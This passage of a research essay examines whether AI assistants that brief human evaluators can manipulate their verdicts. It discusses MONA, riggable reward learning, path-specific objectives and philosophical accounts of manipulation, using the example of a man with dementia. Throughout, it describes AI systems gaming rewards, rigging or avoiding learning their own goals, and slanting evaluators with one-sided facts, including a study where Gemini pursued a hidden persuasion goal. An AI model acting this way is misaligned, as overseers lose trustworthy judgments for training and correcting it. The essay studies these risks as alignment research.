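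MONA protects only against schemes that need more than one step. If the assistant puts the persuasion into the answer itself, a single rating covers both the persuasion and the answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent this kind of sycophancy. The model still has an incentive to make the overseer think that an action will turn out well. Letting the model explain its reasons before the overseer approves the action can make this worse, although an overseer judging a hard moral question may need the explanation.

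The approach also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

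### Standards that the agent cannot influence

A different remedy concerns how an AI learns what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its goal while already pursuing it, like a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor earns only 1 if medicine is. The paper calls such a learning process riggable.

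A child that maximises its reward will even give up some reward to rig the answer. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning the answer. In a small simulation where both parents would have said doctor, the agent did best by its own measure if it never asked, left the question undecided and went straight for the banker's money. It valued this policy at 4.9, but by the correct goal the policy was worth −0.1, compared with 0.9 for doing what the parents would have said. An assistant whose answers do best with uninformed evaluators would similarly gain by leaving them uninformed.

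Armstrong and colleagues want learning to be uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function *R* depends only on which possible world μ the agent is in, and the agent's history *h* only provides evidence about that:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*)

If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable. Whichever parent it asks, it finds out something that was already settled.

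They also define a weaker condition, under which the agent can't change the expected result of its learning. A chess example shows why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The swap leaves the chance of each goal at one half, but the agent makes it because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By analogy, a developer who checked only that assistance left average approval unchanged could miss an assistant that shifted approval from answers it found hard to produce to answers it found easy.

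Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal is written on a sheet of paper in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can choose its own goal by writing on the paper. If the instruction is instead to pursue the goal that would have been on the paper had nobody switched the agent on, writing on it doesn't change the agent's goal.

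For assisted judgment, this would mean grading an answer by the verdict the evaluator would have reached if the assistant had never briefed her. A developer could approximate that verdict by using evaluators who never interact with the assistant, but they would have to judge without its help. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the developer would have to settle most of the standard in advance, but the usual reason for human oversight is that people notice mistakes as they go along.

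### Leaving out the path through the evaluator's mind

The assistant affects its grade through the content of its answer and through its influence on the evaluator's opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding only effects that don't run through what they call delicate state. They use this term for parts of the world that are hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm deliberately, such as a person's political beliefs.

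Let *Z* be the delicate state. To score an action *a*, the developer calculates the reward as if *Z* had developed as it would have under some default action *ā*:

score(*a*) = reward from *a*, with *Z* set to *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>

A simple example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent would push them. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, with "on the path" as its default, pushing no longer raises the score, so the agent goes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person falls in by accident, because it can respond to changes in the delicate state even though it gains nothing from causing them.

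In the dementia case, the delicate state would be the evaluators' opinions. Suppose a standard briefing would lead 60 of 100 evaluators to approve an answer, and the assistant's slanted briefing leads 80 to approve it. The path-specific score is 60 whichever briefing the evaluators see. This scoring method lets evaluators learn something before they grade, as long as what they learn doesn't depend on the assistant. But whoever writes the standard briefing then has the influence over the score that the assistant has lost.

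The default can also be the state of mind the person started with, which gives the same result as freezing a model of her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues show that this proposal and the one about the envelope are special cases of their own proposal, with different defaults. They all require an estimate of what the person would have thought in circumstances that never arose. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. The developer must also be able to observe some of the person's beliefs. A developer can simulate made-up users of an article recommender, but simulating how real people would think about euthanasia is much harder.

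### Influence without an incentive

An assistant with no incentive to change people's minds may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state, in this case people's minds, is stable, meaning that actions not meant to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

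Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation of a recommender system failed this test. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the incentive to shape their preferences reduced this change, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics again and again. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. They also describe how this stability could fail, for instance if the content that most interests people with a certain outlook would also radicalise them.

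An evaluator's assistant can hardly avoid side effects of this kind. The order in which it presents considerations may affect her view, whatever its training rewarded. If training favoured clear and vivid explanations, the assistant might lead with the more dramatic side of a case. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include such side effects in their definition of an incentive to influence. An objective creates this incentive whenever every policy that maximises it causes the person's mental state to develop differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing.

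Protecting the earlier judgment also protects its mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's initial preferences and then optimises for them over many conversations. If the client starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he might later have questioned them. Freezing an evaluator's first opinion would likewise preserve its gaps. A developer could let her read more beforehand, but would then have to decide what she reads.

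An objective that allowed good influence and ruled out bad influence would avoid both faults, but ratings alone may not be enough to define one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch when her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are the same, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat Diana and Bob alike. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would object to what happens to Bob, though a nudge she doesn't want could also be paternalistic.

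*Constructive Alignment* concludes that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that designers should govern it instead of trying for neutrality. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people rate the change from one state of mind to another. Diana could then approve in advance of becoming someone who likes exercise, and Bob could reject becoming a conspiracy theorist. But those ratings would also depend on the person's state of mind when giving them, so Bob might well approve of the change if he were asked after it had happened.

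## The view that influence is acceptable when it informs

An evaluator consults an assistant because she expects to learn something, so an assistant that never changed her mind would be useless to her. What she learns about the man with dementia may be a good reason to change her verdict. Teachers and doctors change people's minds every day, and few people object if they do it fairly. On this view, a slanted briefing is wrong because of how it influences the evaluator. Influence alone isn't wrong, since a good briefing influences her too.

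People who hold the view usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The best argument for the view is that if an assistant can change an evaluator's mind only by giving her reasons, her own reasoning determines which ones succeed. Her new verdict is therefore still her own, and probably better than the old one. A developer could then grade by her later verdicts whenever the assistant had informed her, and discard any it had obtained by manipulation.

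An assistant can't avoid influencing people altogether, either. A surgeon has to mention the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. Some people conclude that choosing the wording deliberately can't be manipulative, since somebody has to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) responds with the case of Jones, who is on a crowded train to a job interview. Jones can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to put some fact first, but it may still be wrong to choose that fact for its effect.

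So the view needs a way to tell informing from manipulating. Philosophers have proposed several.

### Accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would make someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But someone who nags a friend or makes her feel guilty doesn't bypass her reasoning, and most people would call both tactics manipulative. Philosophers can broaden the account to cover every non-rational influence, but then graphic anti-smoking pictures, appeals to the Golden Rule and smart clothes at a job interview also count as manipulation. If they allow some appeals to emotion to count as rational, they have to say which ones, which is the question the account was supposed to answer.

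Other philosophers think that manipulation subverts reason without bypassing it. On Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulator uses someone's ability to respond to reasons to make her respond to them badly. This fits a liar who gives false premises to a person who reasons well. The difficulty for such accounts is that reasons can be moral or self-interested, and can depend on the facts or on what the person believes. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may disagree about which of these kinds of reasons count.

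In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. People can take into account the influences they know about, but a hidden one leads them to act for reasons they can't recognise. On this account, a cafeteria is manipulative if it puts healthy food at eye level so that customers will take more of it without noticing why. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it works openly and helps people think.

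Guilt trips are harder for this account to explain. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like the father are trying and failing to hide their strategy, and that strictly speaking manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation would then disappear as soon as the victim noticed it. Preventing it would become partly the victim's responsibility, and governments might educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

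Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, bases an account of manipulation on the idea of leading someone astray. On this account, people should ideally attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. Their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone further from these ideals, as Iago does in *Othello* when he uses a misplaced handkerchief to suggest adultery and then stokes Othello's jealousy. Vividly describing starving children works on the emotions, but it needn't be manipulative if the speaker thinks the listener is giving the children's suffering too little weight.

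On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own idea of what would be ideal for the other person. Noggle chose this standard to match lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. A sincere racist who spreads racial fear therefore isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that this can be worse than manipulation. The account also has trouble with pressure, because nagging or emotional blackmail can make people give in without causing a false belief or a misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle proposed that pressure leads people into another kind of mistake, acting against their better judgment, but it isn't clear that pressure always works this way.

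Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives another case that Noggle's original account seems to miss. A politician who cares nothing about the environment notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Their beliefs are well founded, so she hasn't led them astray, but Klenk thinks she has manipulated them because she didn't care whether her arguments were any good, as long as they worked. Klenk turns this thought into a definition. A person *M* aims to manipulate a person *S* if and only if:

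- *M* aims for *S* to do, think or feel something, *b*, through some method *m*, and
- *M* disregards whether *m* reveals to *S* any reasons that exist for doing, thinking or feeling *b*.

This covers both the politician and Janice's father, whether or not their targets notice. Klenk first called the fault carelessness but, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), renamed it indifference, because manipulators often plan carefully. In the same post, he extends the definition to systems without intentions by considering what explains their choices. YouTube's "watch next" system selects videos that keep people watching, and the aim of showing them reasons to watch plays no part in the selection, so on Klenk's account the system is manipulative whatever its designers intended.

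A drawback of the definition is its breadth. It counts parents as manipulators when they steer small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because, on this account, manipulation isn't always wrong. Klenk also recognises that the definition risks classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen lists features such as concealment and exploiting weaknesses, none of which is necessary, and argues that manipulation is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between influence that is clearly manipulative and influence that isn't. This may match how people use the word, but a developer would still need a cut-off to decide whether to keep or discard each verdict.

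### Tarsney's definition

Most of these accounts depend on what the influencer intends, believes or cares about, which is hard to establish for a language model. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, which a philosophy journal published in 2025, looks only at the effect on the person. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further away from the behaviour she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it does the same to her beliefs. She is in semi-ideal conditions if:

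- someone has presented her with all available information that is relevant to the question or choice, and
- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the question or choice is.

Available information means whatever is available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. A person endorses a choice if, under these better conditions, she would regard it as appropriate for her actual situation. The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions from what she has seen, reasons well or has unlimited time.

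Tarsney keeps these requirements modest so that researchers can put people in roughly these conditions and find out what they conclude, without having to decide for them what is rational or good. A standard based on true beliefs or good choices could permit an AI to hide a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney thinks AI shouldn't be paternalistic in this way, because developers or regulators would end up promoting their own beliefs and values.

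Tarsney leaves out intent partly because philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have any intentions. Even if they agreed that some do, it would be hard to tell which intention lay behind a particular statement. Tarsney also argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour don't separate simple deception from strategic deception. In strategic deception, a system acts on something like a belief that a claim is false and something like a desire that someone accept it. The difference matters for predicting what the system will do next, but it matters less for deciding whether to trust one evaluator's verdict, because an accidental slant can distort the verdict as much as a planned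 one.

### True facts that all favour one side

True statements can mislead. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group. Every report may be accurate, but viewers will conclude that the group commits an unusual number of crimes.

An assistant could brief an evaluator in the same way. Suppose it has ten true and relevant facts about the man with dementia. Five favour honouring his request, and the other five, such as how much he enjoys his meals and laughs with the nurses, favour setting it aside. The assistant gives her only the five that favour honouring it. Before the briefing she was 45% confident that the doctors should honour the request, and afterwards she is 70% confident and picks answer A. She thought about each fact carefully. Whether the assistant manipulated her depends on the account:

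| Account | The briefing is manipulative if | The briefing isn't manipulative if |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without her thinking about it | She weighs the facts it gives her, as she does here |
| Hidden influence | It conceals the selection in order to exploit her trust | It tells her that it is arguing for one side |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | It omits facts that it considers relevant | It sincerely considers the omitted facts irrelevant |
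| Carelessness (Klenk) | It picks the five facts only because they win approval | It picks them to show her real reasons for honouring the request |
| Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) | With all available information, she would be 35% confident and endorse answer B | With all available information, she would be 75% confident and endorse answer A |

The idea of bypassing reason helps least here, because her reasoning worked normally on the material she had. Renzo's account might do better, since someone could select the facts so that she would reason her way to the wrong answer.

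On the hidden-influence account, the assistant could easily fix the problem by making its influence visible. It could say that it has given only one side, and she could ask for the other. But if she didn't ask, the five facts could move her as far as before.

Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, and gives the example of a charity that doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries. But this requires someone to have judged the information relevant. If training favoured the five facts because evaluators approved of the answers that followed them, nobody may have considered whether the other five mattered. The evaluator would read the same words as in a deliberate deception, but on Noggle's account nobody would have acted manipulatively.

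Klenk's definition does cover that training process, but it gives odd results in two other cases. It depends only on whether the assistant cares about revealing reasons *for* the view it is promoting. An assistant that sincerely wanted to show the evaluator every good reason for honouring the request, and told her nothing else, would not count as manipulative. Another assistant might give her all ten facts, but only because complete briefings had won more approval in training. It would count as manipulative, because it would be as indifferent as the politician who gave good arguments about the environment. Rewarding approval alone could therefore make even a balanced briefing manipulative, and the developer would have to change the training objective to fix it.

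Under Tarsney's definition, the same briefing can be harmful or helpful, depending on where full information would have led the evaluator. The definition can also separate her belief from her choice. Suppose that full information would have made her 55% confident in answer A, and the briefing moved her from 45% to 70%. The briefing was deceptive about the question because it left her farther from 55% than she started. But it wasn't manipulative about the choice, because she would have endorsed answer A with full information too. If the company records only which answer she picks, its records won't show that the briefing distorted her confidence.

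### Testing the process or the outcome

Tarsney's definition tests the outcome, meaning where the person ends up, rather than the process, meaning what the assistant did to get her there. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed and colleagues, focuses on process harms and the mechanisms by which AI persuades. Akbulut and colleagues, who build on that work, explain that manipulation is a process harm because it subverts people's reasoning, even if it fails to change their minds. They also favour testing process because developers can observe how a model behaves before they release it, when its effects on the public are still unknown.

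The two tests can disagree about a well-meant deception. Suppose the assistant frightens the evaluator with an invented story about a neglected patient, and the story moves her towards the verdict she would have endorsed with full information. The assistant deceives her about whether the patient exists, but by Tarsney's definition it doesn't manipulate her choice. Many people would still object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The friend may have been right to do it, but an honest way to help would have been better.

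Tarsney thinks judging influence by its process can also go wrong. A person who follows a trustworthy adviser without thinking has arguably bypassed her own deliberation, but she may choose more wisely as a result. The same would be true of an evaluator who accepted a reliable assistant's account of the medical facts. Tarsney would ask only whether she would endorse the result on informed reflection.

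In experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often an AI model used manipulative tactics and how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour compared with a control group. Participants gave their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one condition the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, while in another they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The frequency of the tactics didn't consistently predict the size of the change. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that rarely uses manipulative tactics will have little influence, or that an influential model must be using them.

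The experiments reveal less about briefings that contain only true facts. The outcome measure included every change of mind, whether the model had manipulated people or given them good reasons. The control group read information cards that also favoured one option, so the comparison would not have shown the effect of one-sided selection.

Legal and company rules combine the two kinds of test. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, whether or not distortion is the aim. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the bans apply only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A slanted briefing that changed one evaluator's grade would rarely cause such harm.

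The companies' own rules have no such threshold and mostly concern process. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and listed selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways of steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution barred its Claude models from exploiting psychological weaknesses, bypassing people's rational agency, or deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. An assistant that deliberately kept the five inconvenient facts from the evaluator would probably break both companies' rules. But both refer to an agenda or an intention, so it is less clear that they cover an unplanned slant that training reinforced because it raised approval.

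### The missing benchmark

An outcome test could catch a slant that nobody planned, but it requires a benchmark. Tarsney would compare people's initial views, their views after reading what the AI wrote, and the views they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. Researchers would have to repeat this for many people and questions, which Tarsney estimates would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model. Tarsney therefore proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context to them.

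Evaluators present another obstacle besides cost. The developer originally wanted to know an evaluator's idealized judgment, and what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions is a less demanding version of that. If the developer could put her in those conditions, it could grade the AI by her verdict there and wouldn't need to ask how the assistant had influenced her. Otherwise, the test of outcome has no standard to compare her judgment with.

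A developer could partly test whether an assistant's influence informs people by having them study a small sample of questions at length and with good information. If the assistant usually moved people towards the conclusions they reached after this study, the developer would have some reason to trust it on other questions. A deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefing and group discussion, could serve as a benchmark.

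Even a perfect version of this procedure would leave some errors in place, because Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well. Suppose employers who had read everything relevant would still prefer CVs with white-sounding names and would endorse that preference. A remark that removed this bias would be manipulative by Tarsney's definition, because it would move them away from the choice they would endorse.

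The benchmark also depends on what people read. Nobody could read all the public information on dementia, consent and euthanasia, so someone has to choose what to include and in what order. An AI assistant would be the obvious tool for this. If the assistant left out how much the man enjoys his days, it would slant the benchmark in the same direction as the briefing, so the briefing would pass the test.

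## The view that assisted reflection cannot vouch for itself

An evaluator who suspected that an AI had slanted her reading list could ask a second AI to check it. She would then need a reason to trust the second AI's idea of a balanced list, and if a third AI supplied that reason, she would need a reason to trust the third. Sceptics think every procedure in which people reflect with an AI's help has this weakness. The evaluator may end up sure of her conclusion and sure that she reached it properly, but the procedure produced both convictions, so neither is independent evidence that it works.

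Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, made much of the case for this view in 2018. Dai's argument applies even to an honest assistant that is trying to help.

### Unfamiliar questions

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples. It can do well on pictures similar to those examples but badly on pictures from a new setting, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it, sometimes by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice.

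Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgments to avoid these problems. People form their values on a fairly narrow range of cases, and outside that range their judgments may be close to random. Dai imagined someone who finds that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player's instincts about games and killing weren't formed on anything like this. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

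Even a well-meaning assistant can produce such cases. If an evaluator asks for the best argument about the man with dementia, the assistant has to search for arguments that she will find good. Suppose it considers 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound. She is a decent judge, so half of the sound arguments would convince her, but only a tenth of the unsound ones. She would then find 50 sound arguments and 90 unsound ones convincing, and an argument picked at random from these 140 would be unsound nearly two times out of three. The wider the assistant searches, the more arguments it will find that convince her only because of some weakness in how she thinks.

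One participant in the 2018 discussions asked how a person's values could be wrong at all if those values are the standard. Dai replied that if someone's responses are more or less random in some kinds of situations, it doesn't seem right to call them that person's real values and try to satisfy them. Another participant thought that people's explicit reasoning should warn them when a case is strange. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can err in the same direction, for instance when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. Cults and conspiracy theories show that human persuaders already get past this check, and Dai doubted that it would hold against much stronger persuaders.

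Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, accepted much of this. He agreed that people judge badly on some inputs, and thought that deliberating correctly was much harder than manipulating people's values. He disagreed mainly about how urgent the problem was compared with others.

### An unequal contest

Some assistants will work for someone who wants a particular verdict, and Dai thinks they have an easier job than assistants that defend people from persuasion. Persuasion is simple to train for because the developer can check whether the target now holds the desired view. A defending assistant has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good measure of that. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would protect her, but she would also stop learning.

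Simple goals are another advantage. Someone who is certain of her values can tell her AI to block any message that might change them, but someone with complicated values who is unsure about some of them can't, because a blocked message might contain an argument she needs. In a debate over the man with dementia, an AI that only wants the evaluator to choose answer A has a clear target, unlike one that wants her to understand the case and be as uncertain as the arguments warrant. The evaluators most willing to reconsider, whom a developer would probably want, are also the easiest for the AI promoting answer A to persuade.

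### Different routes to different conclusions

These arguments assume that there is a right conclusion that people can be led away from. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned whether idealized judgment identifies one. Carlsmith had been inclined to think that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value, but there are many ways to idealize someone, and the resulting versions may value different things.

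The order in which people learn things could be enough to separate them. Suppose 100 evaluators read the same ten texts about dementia and consent over several months. Half of them start with the texts on earlier wishes, and 35 of these 50 end up approving the answer that honours the request. The other half start with the texts on present contentment, and 20 of 50 approve. Everyone has read everything and stands by the result. In the notation used earlier, there is no single state *z* that supplies the correct verdict, but at least two, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, with

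*v*(*y*, *z*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *v*(*y*, *z*<sub>2</sub>)

for some of the evaluators. A developer could discover this by varying the order, and could average the two groups to get 55%. But that figure depends on the decision to split them equally.

Choosing between procedures for reflection requires deciding how much weight to give intuitions against general principles, and who takes part in the discussion. In science, people can prefer the methods that have most often led to correct answers. For a moral question with no independent answer, Carlsmith considers leaving the choice to the person whose values are at stake. But she may be undecided about the procedures now, or have views about them that she would later reject. Relying instead on the opinions she would hold after reflection is circular, because those opinions may depend on which procedure she uses.

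A developer might hope to escape the circle by asking people afterwards whether they endorse the procedure. Let *P* be a procedure, *P*(*s*) the state in which it leaves a person who started in *s*, and *e*(*P*, *s′*) equal to 1 if someone in state *s′* endorses *P*. The procedure passes if

*e*(*P*, *P*(*s*)) = 1

Carlsmith points out that a test of later endorsement is too easy to satisfy. Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting nothing but paperclips could also make that person regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Less extreme cases are harder to classify. A novel might contain no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may consider it a kind of brainwashing, but she would see it as an insight if she read it. Her endorsement afterwards can't settle whether her idealized self should have read the book.

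Adding knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty. A being that had taken in all relevant information would be so unlike any human that the evaluator might not understand its reasons. She would have to use her present judgment to decide whether to trust it.

Carlsmith allows that a person's many possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal and still nearly all agree that torturing cats is wrong. A developer could rely on assisted judgment where a wide range of reasonable procedures lead to the same verdict. That would help with many questions, though perhaps not with euthanasia.

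### Choosing one's own experiences

Dai suggested in 2018 that an AI aim at what people would conclude in a safe and familiar setting, where nobody could manipulate them. A critic objected that people sheltered in this way would lack experiences they need. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable method of interrogation but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. He presumably knew beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but knowing this hadn't been enough to make him think it unacceptable.

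Christiano replied that an idealization need not shelter anyone from experience. If people think an experience would improve their views, their idealized selves can choose to have it, without the limits of time or technology that real people face. Dai added that they could also wait until they were ready. The critic withdrew the objection. For an evaluator, this could mean deciding for herself whether and when to visit a dementia ward or talk to families who have faced the same choice.

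The reply answers the charge that idealized people would be too sheltered, but it doesn't address the sceptics' main worry. The evaluator chooses the experiences she believes will improve her views, and an assistant can influence that belief. It might sincerely tell her that a visit to the ward would only make her sentimental, or that nobody can judge the case without one. She could choose before she talks to any AI, but then she wouldn't know about the options that only the AI could have suggested.

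Asking her for guidance doesn't avoid this. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), describes an AI that wants to know whether some way of dealing with people would be manipulative. It can predict that they will say yes if it words the question one way and no if it words it another. By choosing the wording it chooses the answer, even if it wants the decision to be theirs. Christiano's essay on protecting deliberation from competition has no clean solution either. People need to talk to one another to improve their views, but the same conversations let them mislead one another.

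### Slow philosophy

In 2025 Dai took up the issue with Geoffrey Irving, whose work on debate then included the protocol that tolerates a small fraction of wrong human answers. Dai worried that debaters would ask people questions they had never considered. People have a general method for dealing with such questions, philosophising, but it is slow. A judge who must give a verdict by the end of a debate may answer while confused, or accept an argument that would have proved unsound over the following decades.

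Irving broadly shared the concern and suggested making part of the subject formal, so the system would depend less on human answers. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formalization is right. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for learning from evidence, both produced proposals that looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Dai knew of no philosophical problem whose formal solution had clearly lasted.

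Irving thought these theories had lasted the way Newtonian physics has, because they are useful in many cases despite being wrong in some. Physicists noticed where Newton's theory broke down long before they had a replacement, and an AI system could similarly report that a question lies outside the range where people's theories are reliable. It would then leave some questions unanswered, which Irving considered acceptable unless people were competing with others who had better theories. Dai doubted that anyone could say exactly where that range ends. Philosophers also tend to accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, as the long split between analytic and continental philosophy may illustrate. Dai hopes that people still make progress if left to themselves, but thinks the process is too fragile to survive much outside pressure.

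Irving's proposal would help a developer who can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. The dementia case shows how hard that can be. Promises and wills are familiar, but it isn't obvious whether a request that binds a man who no longer remembers making it is an ordinary case of the same kind.

### Could better AI philosophers do the grading?

An optimist can reply that people sometimes get hard philosophical questions right, so AIs could learn to do it too. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AIs could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. The post proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, even when they disagree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works if people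 can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and if the same is true of the AIs at every later step. Agreement between separately trained AIs would be further evidence that they had found the truth.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Agreement among AIs would also be weaker evidence if they had learned from mostly the same texts. On Forethought's own podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires.

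In a second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. Instead of grading the AIs' philosophy directly, they would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and trust that one on the rest. This gives the evaluator a reason to trust an assistant that doesn't come from the assistant's influence on her. But the plan assumes that methods that work on checkable questions will also work on moral ones, and Bentham's Bulldog allows that moral truth may depend on starting with the right intuitions. For example, preferring simple theories may work in physics because the physical world is often simple, but that is no reason to prefer the simpler view of euthanasia.

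Training can interfere with an AI's philosophical reasoning as well. Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) argues that a philosophically competent AI should be unsure what is right and might therefore hesitate to simply serve human interests. Training it to be more obedient could suppress or distort that reasoning. The evaluator would then be consulting an AI whose developer had already discouraged it from reaching some conclusions.

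### What the sceptics recommend

For grading, the view mainly implies that developers should be patient. They could give evaluators weeks instead of minutes, and delay training on verdicts about questions people have only just begun to discuss. This would slow them down. Dai pressed Irving's team on how competitive their system needed to be, because a careful developer may lose to one that trains on quick verdicts. Patience also doesn't help much if people spend the extra weeks talking to the same assistant.

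Developers could also keep a record of judgments that people made without any AI. If assisted and unassisted evaluators increasingly disagree, the developer at least learns that the assistance is having an effect. One commenter in the 2018 discussions went further and called gut instinct the real safety check, since people can sense that killing a whole class of people is wrong even when a grand theory would justify it. Dai answered with the game with the sentient creatures, where instinct offers little guidance. Unassisted judgments still contain people's original mistakes, so they are better as a warning than as a standard. They will also become harder to collect as AI influences more people's opinions.

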